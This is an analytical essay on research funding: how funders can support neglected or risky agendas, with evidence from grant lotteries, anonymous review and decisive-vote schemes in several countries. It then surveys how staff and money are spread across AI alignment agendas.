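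A field can rarely tell in advance whether it faces one of the hard problems, because its members are still trying to discover how much better one option is than another. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore think that telling researchers to communicate less is poor advice. They recommend collecting more data, adding researchers, or having people sometimes test options they think are inferior. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, rings did better than fully connected groups when researchers tried the less favoured option 5% of the time, but worse when they tried it 35% of the time.

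Rosenstock and colleagues also describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which some researchers push a conclusion regardless of the evidence. Connected groups did better in that model too. If some of a field's advocates behave this way, open sharing of results protects everyone else. Rosenstock and colleagues still found, across the different models, that a period of disagreement is useful.

The best-known historical example of a field agreeing too soon is also in doubt. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered in the 1980s that a bacterium was the major cause. In the usual account, the field had dropped the bacterial explanation because of one widely read study from 1954, in which Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in their stomach linings. His method was unsuitable for detecting the kind that causes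 ulcers.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found hardly any research on the bacterial explanation. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their results. Surgery and acid-reducing drugs also seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of harm from fast communication, partly because a widely read mistake also reaches more people who could spot it.

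The history of ulcer research fits neglect better. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron identified spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable. Palmer cited their paper, but hardly anyone followed it up. The study was small and inconclusive, so doctors had some reason to ignore it. They also had more than two explanations to choose from, since many blamed stress, personality or a combination of causes. A few stubborn bacteriologists might have helped, but the field might also have needed equally stubborn supporters of several other theories, most of which were wrong.

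### A hundred long shots

A funder who accepts the case for exploration still has to decide how many unlikely agendas to support. AE Studio, a software company that looks for overlooked alignment agendas, argues for supporting many. If there are 100 neglected agendas, each with an independent 1% chance of being crucial to solving alignment, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 agendas, the chance is over 99%.

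The arithmetic is right, and AE Studio acknowledges that the model is highly simplified. The assumption of independence does most of the work, however. Agendas in one field often share a premise, for example that methods developed on today's language models will carry over to much more powerful systems. Suppose that all 100 agendas need the same premise, which has a 30% chance of being true, and that each agenda still has a 1% chance overall. If the premise is true, each must then have a chance of 1 in 30. The chance that at least one is crucial is

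0.3 × [1 − (1 − 1/30)^100] ≈ 0.29

The expected number of crucial agendas is one in both cases, but with a shared premise the funder will probably have either none or about three. Adding agendas barely helps, since even a million could not raise the chance of having at least one crucial agenda above 30%. If the 100 agendas instead fall into ten groups of ten, and each group depends on a different, unrelated premise, the chance rises to 59%. A funder that wants many attempts should therefore count the different premises it is backing as well as the projects.

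The result is also sensitive to the other numbers. Each row of this table changes one assumption in the original calculation:

| Assumption | Chance that at least one agenda is crucial |
|---|---|
| 100 independent agendas at 1% each | 63% |
| All 100 share a premise with a 30% chance of being true | 29% |
| Ten groups, each with its own such premise | 59% |
| 80 of the 100 have no chance at all | 18% |
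| Each agenda has a 0.1% chance | 10% |
| The funder recognises a crucial agenda only half the time | 39% (crucial and recognised) |

The fourth row matters because competent researchers may already have rejected some of these agendas for good reason. AE Studio chose 1% as an example, and nobody has measured the true figure. It may be lower for agendas that experts have rejected, or higher for agendas they have never seen. A funder who cannot tell the two kinds apart will fund many attempts that had no chance of succeeding.

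Even good attempts require money and people. In AE Studio's calculation, the first agenda raises the chance of success by one percentage point and the hundredth by only 0.37 points, though they may cost the same. Each agenda also needs enough effort for a fair attempt. If agendas start slowly and each needs 30 people to reach its full potential, 100 researchers spread across 100 agendas might make no progress on any of them, while the same people in three well-staffed teams might achieve more. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile also depends on what the established agendas would have done with the money, which the calculation leaves out.

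Finally, a crucial agenda is of little use if nobody recognises its importance. Kitcher's chemists could tell at once whether a proposed structure was correct, and Zollman's doctors could count how many patients recovered. Alignment researchers have no such test for methods meant for AI systems that don't exist yet. A pilot can make an agenda look more or less promising than it is, and if the field wrongly concludes that the agenda has failed, researchers may be less willing to pursue it than if nobody had tried it.

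## Funding rules tried in other sciences

Some funders in other sciences have changed their rules to reduce the influence of advocacy. Some hide applicants' identities so that reviewers can't be swayed by reputation. Others draw lots among good proposals, or spread the reviewing across many people, so that a slightly better pitch doesn't decide the result. A few do almost the opposite and let one reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject.

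Announcing that a programme is for risky research probably changes little by itself. The European Commission set up the European Research Council to support high-risk, high-reward work. But Stephan and Franzoni (2023) report in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* that, in a study by Veugelers and colleagues, applicants for the council's early-career grants were less likely to win if they had a record of novel research.

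Lotteries are easy to mistake for experiments on how to choose research. If a funder draws lots among good proposals, the winners and losers differ only by chance, so comparing them later shows what the money achieved. It does not show whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel would. To find that out, a funder would have to assign batches of proposals at random to one rule or the other, and none of these programmes did so:

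| Programme | Rule | Available comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 Ideas, Austria | Anonymous proposals, then a jury and a lottery | Unfunded applicants and a conventional programme |
| Explorer Grants, New Zealand | Quality check, then a lottery | Lottery winners and losers |
| Small Research Grants, British Academy | Quality check, then a lottery | Applicants before and after the change |
| Freiraum, Germany | Lottery, then peer review | Applicants before and after the change |
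| Open Up, Germany | Applicants review one another | A panel's choices from the same proposals |
| Villum Experiment, Denmark | Anonymous proposals and decisive votes | Reviewers' scores for the same proposals |
| Howard Hughes investigators, US | Long-term support for chosen people | Similar scientists with ordinary grants |

Only the New Zealand comparison used random assignment. The results of the others may partly reflect differences between the applicants, or other changes made at the same time.

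### Anonymous proposals in Austria

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) launched 1000 Ideas in 2019 for basic research that is too speculative for its ordinary grants. Winners receive €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years, according to Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*. The consultants who evaluated the programme for the FWF, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program*, describe the procedure:

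1. Applicants submit a short proposal without their name, institution or track record.
2. Two members of the FWF's own board score it from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform a field and on its approach.
3. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to two members of an international jury. The jury sees the others only if one of its members volunteers to read them, and the board groups separately those on which its two scores were far apart.
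4. The jury meets, recommends some proposals for immediate funding and declares others "worthy of funding".
5. The board draws further winners from the second group, about as many as the jury chose outright. Nobody learns which way they won.

By 2025, 107 of 1,135 applications had succeeded, or about 9%.

Hiding applicants' names works less well in a small country. Most of the jury have little to do with Austrian research and have agreed not to look applicants up. But the board makes the first and largest cut, and its members belong to the same research community as the applicants. One reviewer, who knew of only seven other people able to do similar work, had guessed applicants' identities twice and been right once. Vingre and colleagues recommend a separate, professionally supported first screening that takes no account of identity. Otherwise, a well-known advocate may still have an advantage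 at the stage where most proposals fail.

In the evaluators' survey, half of the winners said they already had the idea but had never sought money for it, and another 48% said the call had prompted it. Unsuccessful applicants gave similar answers. Only 2% of winners and 8% of unsuccessful applicants said they had tried and failed to fund the idea elsewhere. An open call for strange ideas, judged without regard to reputation, therefore seems to bring out work that no funder has yet considered, which makes the programme especially relevant to ideas without advocates. However, these answers are self-reported, and only 29% of the unsuccessful applicants replied.

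Most winners (56%) also said their project would not have happened without the grant. This suggests the programme paid for extra research, though winners have some reason to give that answer.

### Whether the Austrian lottery chose bolder work

Vingre and colleagues compared applicants' earlier publications with their chances of winning, and conclude that the lottery made past citations matter less and novelty matter more. Applicants whose earlier papers drew on a wider range of disciplines (one standard deviation above average) were 2 percentage points less likely to win when proposals were decided without the lottery, but 10.5 points more likely to win in the lottery.

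The draw can't have favoured interdisciplinary applicants, because a fair lottery gives every proposal in the pool the same chance. The pool was small, as the evaluators acknowledge, and the difference may be due to luck or to how they classified the cases. The conclusion about citations has a similar problem. Outside the lottery, an applicant's citation record made almost no difference to the result, as one would expect if reviewers could not see the records, so a lottery could do little to reduce reliance on citations.

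There is also some evidence that the jury did not need a lottery to choose risky work. Of the people whose projects it funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those who entered the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. A jury told to look for risk may therefore be able to find it, though the groups were small.

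After accounting for average trends and differences between researchers, citation scores varied more for 1000 Ideas winners (standard deviation 3.0) than for winners of the FWF's standard grants (2.5). Vingre and colleagues credit the programme with this wider spread, because the corresponding difference between the two groups of unsuccessful applicants was not statistically significant. But the standard deviations for those groups were almost the same as for the winners, at 3.0 and 2.5, so the programme may simply attract people whose work has more varied results.

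Average citations did not clearly rise after a 1000 Ideas grant. The clearest change was that winners' papers drew on a wider mix of disciplines than unsuccessful applicants' papers, by about 5% of the typical score. This modest shift in the kind of research people did is weak evidence of whether the research was better.

Failures were common, as they should be in a programme for long shots. According to Vingre's summary, around a quarter of winners missed their original aims. The figure in the full evaluation is 21%, but another 45% of respondents still had projects under way. Among respondents whose projects had finished, the failure rate was nearly 40%, based on about 30 people. Many described what they had learned from the failure, and one called the project "a learning success but not a publishing success". At the other extreme, researchers on one project found that switching off a single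 gene raised the survival of mice with cerebral malaria from 0% to 100%.

Winners' funding records list €47.5 million in later grants, almost three times the €16.3 million that the FWF had spent. That total probably includes money only loosely connected to the original projects. In the survey, 12 winners who had secured follow-on funding reported about €6.2 million in total. Later grants are also weak evidence that an idea was good, because the Dutch study of applicants who narrowly won or lost found that winning one grant helps people win others. The FWF plans to keep 1000 Ideas as a separate programme, if its budget allows.

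### The randomised comparison in New Zealand

New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major government funder to allocate research money by lottery, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). Since 2013, reviewers have shortlisted applicants for its Explorer Grants, and a random draw has decided who on the shortlist receives money.

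Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. They report the results as ratios, where 1 means that winners and losers did equally well:

| Outcome | Winners compared with losers | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

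Grant winners published 5% fewer papers than losers, but the true effect could easily be a third fewer or 39% more, so the result doesn't mean that the grants achieved nothing. In an announcement from HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, calls the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept.

Even a much larger study of this kind would not answer a funder's main question, which is whether a panel could have picked better projects from the same shortlist. It would only show whether money helped people who had passed the quality check. Paper counts are also a poor measure of exploratory research, because a researcher who quickly discovers that an idea is wrong may have used the grant well and have nothing to publish.

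These lotteries appeal to people who study funding mainly because they create a fair comparison group at almost no cost. A funder could follow the losers as carefully as the winners and combine the results from several years. Barnett and colleagues suggest that wider use of lotteries could produce much better estimates of what research funding achieves.

### A larger pool at the British Academy

In 2022 the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery for its Small Research Grants. Its fellows check whether each proposal meets a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners at random from the applicants who pass, about 60% of the total. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that the pool of applicants has grown by about 70%.

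The mix of applicants changed too. Asian and British Asian researchers made up 13% of applications before the lottery and 19% afterwards, while their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Selection changed only slightly in their favour, with their share of awards going from 85% to 89% of their share of applications, so almost all of the increase in awards came from the larger number of applications.

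Other things might have made the scheme more popular after 2022, so *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared applicants for the small grants with applicants for two of the Academy's fellowships. It estimates that the new system brought in about 500 more applicants a year, from both more and less research-intensive universities. The comparison makes a general trend a less likely explanation. But the Academy also wanted the new process to take less of applicants' time, so the lottery may not have been the main reason more people applied.

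A larger pool doesn't necessarily lead to better research. Suppose that 360 proposals pass the threshold and 36 of them are outstanding, so a random winner has a 10% chance of being outstanding. If the pool grows to 660 and contains 46 outstanding proposals, the chance falls to 7%. With the same number of grants, the Academy would on average fund fewer outstanding proposals, despite having attracted ten more. It would benefit from the larger pool only if the new applicants were at least as good as the original ones, or if its fellows set a higher threshold. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too few to judge the research.

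A lottery seems to affect who applies more than what they propose. Vingre and colleagues cite a survey of New Zealand applicants in which 69% said the lottery had not changed their approach to the application and 75% said it had not changed the time they spent on it. In Austria, fewer than half of the unsuccessful applicants knew there was a lottery. A funder that wants bolder proposals should probably ask for them directly.

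### Drawing lots before anyone reads the proposal

Drawing lots after peer review saves applicants and reviewers little work. A German foundation for innovation in higher education therefore held the lottery before peer review in its Freiraum programme, which offers up to €400,000 over two years. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied the results in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*.

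In 2024, 5,792 eligible people submitted a statement of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation invited 500 of them, chosen at random, to write a full proposal. Reviewers assessed the 461 proposals that arrived, and the foundation funded 152. The foundation removed near-identical statements from the same group, so enthusiasts could not improve their odds by submitting several versions of the same idea.

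Luebber and colleagues estimate that applicants, reviewers and staff spent time worth €4.2 million on the 2024 round, and that the cost would have been €13.1 million if everyone had gone straight to a full proposal. The second figure depends on how many applicants said they would have written one, and few people answered the surveys. It also compares the lottery with an expensive alternative. The lottery probably saved little compared with what the foundation did in 2022, when it closed the call after 600 proposals.

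The earlier first-come, first-served rule also complicates the results on gender. Women made up 41% of applicants and 38% of winners in 2022, compared with 45% and 47% in 2024. Times Higher Education's *German public funder trials first-come, first-served grant call* reports that the organisers of the 2022 call had hoped people who could move fast would have better-developed ideas. But a race may have put off people with less free time, many of them women, so the lottery might compare less well with an ordinary competition. The increase in women's share of winners would also not have been statistically significant by the usual standard if the researchers had tested for a change in either direction.

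Nobody has shown that the winning projects were better or worse. Reviewers said the proposals were about as good as they had expected, but Luebber and colleagues were not allowed to assess the full texts. Freiraum also supports new ways of teaching, so its results may not carry over to research.

A lottery before review removes any advantage from a famous name or a polished pitch at that stage, but it treats excellent and hopeless ideas alike. Each Freiraum applicant had about a 9% chance of reaching a reviewer, so if one of the 5,792 ideas had been far better than all the others, the foundation would have had about a 91% chance of missing it. Drawing lots first makes sense when many proposals are about equally good and reviewing is expensive, but it is a poor method for a funder trying to find rare, neglected agendas.

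### When applicants review one another

A funder can also reduce the influence of individual advocates by having more people judge the proposals. In distributed peer review, everyone who applies to a call also reviews some of the other applications. Astronomers developed the method to allocate telescope time. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tried it in 2024 on Open Up, a programme for the humanities and social sciences. *Applicants as Reviewers*, by Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025), evaluates the trial.

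At the Volkswagen Foundation, applicants each scored four or five proposals, while a conventional panel judged the same proposals separately. The foundation had committed to funding both groups' choices, according to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*. This is a better comparison than one between different programmes or years, because both groups judged the same proposals. But it compares how the two groups chose, and the funded research will take longer to judge.

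The Volkswagen Foundation reports in *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* that each reviewer spent about 60% less time reading and scoring than a panel member did. Because there were many more reviewers, each proposal still received at least three times as much attention in total. The panel's process had advanced 80% of the proposals that applicants recommended to its final stage. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* reports that UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder, plans to use the method more widely after its own trial more than halved reviewing time.

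The researchers found no sign that applicants marked down their rivals, and many gave others the highest score. Stafford, one of the researchers, suggests in the commentary *Distributed Peer Review* that most people acted in good faith and knew too little to cheat effectively. That could change if the method became routine and people learned how to exploit it.

Stafford was more struck by how unstable the choices were. With a different random assignment of reviewers, the foundation would very probably have chosen different winners. Adding reviewers would not have solved this, because scores for the same proposal varied too much to produce a consistent ranking. Stafford suspects that reviewers applied different standards, some caring most about methods and others about possible impact.

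This is an argument for a lottery among good proposals, but Stafford thinks trying to improve the reviewing is just as reasonable. Stephan and Franzoni suggest asking separately how valuable a result would be and how likely it is, then multiplying the two. A safe project worth 3 points with a 90% chance of success would score 2.7, while a bold one worth 10 points with a 30% chance would score 3. A reviewer who had to give a single mark might think mainly about the bold project's 70% chance of failure. No funder had tried separate scoring when Stephan and Franzoni proposed it in 2023.

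Distributed review takes power from a few well-placed judges, but it may favour whatever is already popular among applicants. Suppose that 10% of applicants are sympathetic to an unusual approach. If five applicants chosen at random review a proposal that uses it, there is a 59% chance that none of the five is sympathetic. For an approach that 60% of applicants like, the chance is 1%. An agenda with many followers would therefore usually have supporters among its reviewers, even if none of them meant to promote it.

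### One decisive vote

On a panel, one sceptic may have more influence than one enthusiast, which can disadvantage ideas that only one member likes. Stephan and Franzoni describe an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which reviewers saw the scores that others had given. Reviewers tended to lower their own scores when others had been more critical, but did not raise them when others had been more favourable.

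A decisive vote, or golden ticket, gives the enthusiast a way round this. The best-known example is the Villum Experiment, a Danish programme for technical and natural science. In 2022 it gave 51 researchers a total of 100 million kroner, or about $280,000 each. Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* describes the steps for each application:

1. Staff and members of a working group check that it is eligible.
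2. Three members of a 21-person international panel rate the anonymous proposal independently. The panel never meets.
3. Each panel member may cast one decisive vote for a single application.
4. The foundation ranks the fundable applications by their ratings and tries to fund all those with a decisive vote.
5. The working group and staff then look at applicants' CVs. They can disqualify an applicant but cannot change the ranking.

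On the review form for the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment*, reviewers assess an idea's originality, its potential impact, and whether it would be unlikely to suit a conventional programme. They must explain a decisive vote in writing and say whether they could identify the applicant. The foundation looks at CVs last, so it can reject someone who is unable to do the work while not rewarding anyone for being famous.

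Anonymity does not remove every inequality between applicants. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) found a small gender gap in success rates among 2,041 Villum applications, and attributes it to differences between disciplines and a shortage of very experienced women among the applicants. People who have had more support may write better proposals, and hiding their names doesn't remove that advantage.

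About 15% of Villum's budget has gone to proposals with decisive votes, and Stephan and Franzoni report that about half of those would have failed on their scores alone, so the votes redirected roughly 7% or 8% of the money. The Volkswagen Foundation also used decisive votes, and none of the proposals it funded this way would have succeeded on scores. The votes probably went to projects that other reviewers disliked, but nobody has shown that those projects turned out well. Both programmes made other changes at the same time, and neither tested the votes in a randomised trial.

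Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, points out that so few projects depend on these votes that a funder would need many years to collect enough cases to evaluate them. The US National Science Foundation had been planning its own version but had published no report on it by October 2025.

Villum's applicants cannot use their reputations, but a reviewer who casts a decisive vote for an idea becomes its advocate, with the power to fund it as well as recommend it. The outcome then depends on who sits on the panel. If the foundation assigned proposals to its 21 reviewers at random, an idea that would excite only one of them would have a 14% chance of reaching that person. An equally good idea that would excite three would have a 39% chance of reaching at least one. Matching proposals to experts would improve the odds, but only for topics on which the panel has an expert.

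This can still improve on ordinary advocacy. A reviewer has only one vote for several proposals, so supporting one means passing over the others. The vote also helps an author who has a good idea but is bad at selling it.

The timing of the vote affects how well it works. If reviewers vote before they know what others think, they may waste the vote on a proposal that would have won anyway, as apparently happened with half of Villum's votes. If they vote after a discussion, they can save it for a proposal that is about to lose, but Feliciani warns that they may be afraid to use it once they hear that everyone else dislikes the proposal. Collecting the votes in private after the scores are known could remedy this. Feliciani also suggests asking reviewers to explain why they expect the panel to reject the proposal, which would make it harder to use the vote as a favour.

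### Trusting a manager or a researcher

Some funders give one person charge of a whole budget. At ARPA-E, the US agency for early-stage energy technology, programme directors read outside reviews but do not have to follow the scores. Goldstein and Kearney studied the directors' decisions and found that they favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about, particularly those that at least one reviewer rated highly.

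Programme officers may not use the discretion they are given. The US National Science Foundation once let its officers award small grants for exploratory research without outside review. Wagner and Alexander evaluated the scheme and judged that some of the projects had produced important results, but they also found that officers spent much less on these grants than the rules allowed. If a project fails, an officer who chose it alone cannot share the blame with a review panel. A funder that wants managers to take risks may therefore have to tell them how many failures it expects.

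A programme manager is also a kind of advocate. Like the alignment grantmakers who headhunt founders, a manager can look for work that nobody has submitted, which no lottery or anonymous review can do. But the manager's tastes and contacts limit what the programme finds. Appointing several managers with different backgrounds, or giving each a fixed term, would make it less likely that the same agendas miss out every year.

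Another approach is to choose researchers and let them decide what to work on. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared Howard Hughes investigators, who receive long grants and do not have to show early results, with similar scientists supported by the NIH. According to Stephan and Franzoni's summary, the investigators used more novel keywords and produced both more hits and more flops. One would expect this if they took more risks. But the institute may have chosen people who were already more adventurous, and matching scientists on their records cannot fully rule this out.

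Long-term support also tends to be expensive. The NIH's Pioneer Awards for risky research provide $700,000 a year for five years, and only about seven people win one each year. Stephan and Franzoni know of no clear evidence on whether such NIH programmes lead to riskier work. Researchers with this support have to convince a funder only once, and can then spend years on an idea that nobody else would back. But they first have to win a competition that selects people, and a strong reputation is likely to help them do so.

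## Which alignment agendas get people and money

To find neglected agendas, a funder needs to know where effort already goes. In alignment, the fullest public record is a series of "shallow reviews" that Arb Research has published every year since 2023. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted $5,000 to update the first edition (*Arb Research shallow review of AI safety research*) and also paid for the 2025 edition.

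For the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the reviewers collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers, and posts from the field's discussion forums. A language model filtered and sorted the links, but it made systematic omissions, so people went through them again by hand. The reviewers then listed the agendas and wrote an entry for each, usually with its funders, some of the people involved, the year's outputs and an estimate of its full-time staff. They asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

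This method favours agendas with established advocates. The reviewers picked up anything written by the 120 researchers, regardless of its vocabulary, but could easily miss an outsider's paper that used different terms. The latest edition has about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024. The reviewers think the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have brought the total to only 360, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search.

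### Large and small agendas

Of the roughly 70 agendas in the 2025 edition, 63 have their own staffing estimate. Four of these have at least 100 full-time staff and 18 have at most ten. The table shows some agendas of each size, along with iterative alignment, which is a broader group of methods.

| Agenda | Estimated staff | Outputs listed | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by training on their outputs) | Over 500 | 18 | Most of the industry |
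| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their failures) | 100+ | 57 | AI companies, UK government, philanthropies |
| Capability evaluations (testing what models can do) | 100+ | 34 | Nearly everyone |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model) | 100+ | 6 | Most large AI companies |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 1–10 | 10 | None listed |
| Brain-like AGI safety (how the brain produces social instincts) | 1–5 | 6 | Astera Institute |
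| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 | 6 | Four, including Coefficient Giving |

The smallest agendas are mostly theoretical. All eight theory agendas with a staffing estimate have ten people or fewer, and the *Shallow review* lists 65 outputs for its whole theory section, only slightly more than for red-teaming alone. But output counts are a poor guide to effort. More than 100 people work on safeguards, yet the review lists only six outputs for that agenda, probably because companies keep much of the work private.

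Companies pay for most of the largest agendas, so philanthropists have little say over them. The learning-theoretic agenda is a better case for studying philanthropy. It has only about three staff, although its funders include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two British government bodies. Funders clearly know about it, so something other than obscurity must keep it small, such as a shortage of people who can do the mathematics or doubts about what extra money would achieve.

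Effort also looks uneven across the problems that agendas address. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that could help with corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. That makes corrigibility a reasonable place to look for neglected work, although six well-staffed agendas could involve more people than 24 tiny ones.

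### How rough the figures are

The staffing estimates are quick guesses by people who call themselves non-specialists in almost all of the work they cover. The ranges for the eight theory agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people.

Comparing editions is even less reliable. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) puts iterative alignment at more than 1,000 staff and red-teaming at 10 to 50. The next year's edition puts them at a minimum of 500 and more than 100. The reviewers probably changed whom they counted, since companies are unlikely to have cut half of their iterative alignment staff in a growing field.

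Money is even harder to track. The 2024 edition gives publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. Some figures are exact, such as $74,000 for Simplex, a small interpretability group, and $700,050 for Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. For capability evaluations, one of the largest agendas, it lists only "Tens of millions?" The reviewers had hoped to show funders how much each agenda had already received, but they found this hard and dropped the funding totals from the latest edition (2025).

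Some entries also contained plain errors. In a comment under the *Shallow review*, AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment agendas, pointed out that its entry listed three outputs under titles that did not exist. The links led to real work, but the entry also cited a critique that seems to have been entirely invented, probably by a language model. The current entry, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, lists a real paper and estimates that 15 people work on the agenda. AE Studio caught the errors because it was watching its own entry, and an agenda with no advocate might have nobody to notice them.

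### What researchers said in 2024

AE Studio also ran the best-known survey of what alignment researchers think of their field. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people, nearly all of whom responded to posts on the forum LessWrong. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each respondent with a current grant for alignment research. It gave $3,720, which implies 93 qualified.

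Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale and then predicted how the community as a whole would rate them. One statement was that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". On its website, AE Studio says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers believe "today's methods" will solve the problem in time. That wording goes slightly further than the question, because a researcher could expect current research to solve alignment in time by producing better methods.

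The respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), less about getting AI systems to solve alignment, and least about theory. They also predicted this ranking accurately, although they misjudged their colleagues' views on other questions. For example, most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did.

Berg and colleagues found no sign that many researchers privately value theory but wrongly believe that everyone else dismisses it, and the accurate predictions count against this explanation for its neglect. If such hidden support existed, an advocate could revive theory just by speaking up. Most researchers seem sincerely less interested, so an advocate for a theoretical agenda would have to change their minds.

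AE Studio has an interest in these results. Berg and colleagues say openly that they are excited about neglected approaches, and conclude that the field's pessimism supports pursuing more of them. That pessimism could equally support putting more people on the leading agendas, or slowing AI development, which over 60% of respondents favoured. Berg and colleagues also suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is easier to measure and more prestigious. That may be true, but they present it as their interpretation, not as a survey result.

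The written answers discuss advocates most directly. In AE Studio's summary, respondents describe the community as "small, insular, and overly influenced by a few thought leaders", and some worry that it rewards good communication over good research. A language model condensed these answers and AE Studio chose which points to emphasise, so the summary doesn't show how many people held these views.

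One reader of the fuller forum version, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, said they had given up on the survey because it was long and asked irrelevant questions. They suspected that those who finished it were mostly junior people who valued their time less. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding, about 75% had done this work for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading organisations.

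This reply shows that the respondents were real researchers, but they may not have been typical. A single employee was enough to put an organisation on the list, and most respondents were under 30. The ranking has some outside support, since a representative of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, commented that its applicants and prospective mentors had similar priorities. There is no similar support for the share of respondents who thought the field was on track.

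### Newer surveys

More recent surveys point in a similar direction. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists in AI reliability and security to score research areas out of 5 for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two scores. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, or 19.7 out of 25. However, very few people seem to have rated each area, apparently nine for monitoring AI agents and four for evaluations of hacking ability.

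A funder should not treat such a ranking as a list of what to fund next. An area with 200 researchers can score as highly as one with two, although the next grant would probably achieve more in the smaller area. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* more usefully asks people where the next dollar is best spent, and tells them not to answer with the area they think is most important overall.

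Advocacy can also affect the surveys. Disagreements about how the field allocates its resources partly prompted the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. It polled people at an event where participants also circulated memos arguing for particular priorities. When a reader suggested that the memos had influenced the answers, the organiser agreed but thought the effect was small, because many people had probably completed the survey before reading the memos.

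### Agendas whose advocates moved on

If agendas depend on their advocates, they should shrink when those advocates leave. A few cases have public records, but in each, something else changed too.

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in July 2023 to build AI systems that could help align much more capable ones. It was a large expansion from OpenAI's scalable alignment team, which *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had put at about seven people earlier that year. Superalignment's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. By late 2025, according to the *Shallow review*, the team had no named successor at OpenAI, but Leike was leading a scalable alignment team at Anthropic. Other groups were still working on a problem the OpenAI team had made prominent, weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

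Disappointing results are an unlikely explanation, because the team existed for less than a year. But Leike said on leaving that the team had struggled to get computing power, so OpenAI may have stopped giving the agenda priority before its advocates left. The approach also wasn't especially popular beforehand. Respondents to AE Studio's survey, published on 3 May 2024, less than two weeks before Leike left, already preferred evaluations and interpretability to getting AI to solve alignment.

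Iterated amplification is harder to trace because parts of it now have other names. Paul Christiano developed the idea at OpenAI. In this method, a person answers hard questions with help from several copies of an AI system, researchers train a new system to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats with the improved system. Christiano left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which turned to other problems. The 2025 review has no separate entry for iterated amplification, although Google DeepMind has a team for "amplified oversight".

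The agenda may have lost momentum because Christiano changed direction, but the technology changed as well. When OpenAI released a model that reasons through many steps before it answers, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* asked whether this was "the revenge of factored cognition". Factored cognition is the closely related idea of solving a hard problem by splitting it into easier ones. If so, companies have taken up part of the agenda because it makes their products more capable, and no alignment researcher needed to promote it. Adopting it for this reason does not automatically bring the safety benefits that Christiano hoped for.

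ARC lost its founder to the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Colleagues such as Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu continued its main theoretical agenda, which is to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to predict rare failures. The 2025 review lists five outputs and up to ten staff. This fits the finding from biomedicine that colleagues can sustain an author's work, but these colleagues also still had ARC to employ them.

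Impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires, have fared worse. Victoria Krakovna and Alex Turner each proposed one around 2018 and 2019. Both now work at Google DeepMind. The *Shallow review* has no entry for impact measures, and it names Turner under agendas about how prompts and training data shape a model's behaviour. Researchers had mostly tested impact measures on agents in small simulated worlds, and interest in such agents fell as language models took over. The advocates may have left because of this shift, which would make their departure a result of the agenda's decline rather than its cause. Companies now use language models as agents that act on real computers, so a funder could reasonably ask whether impact measures have become relevant again.

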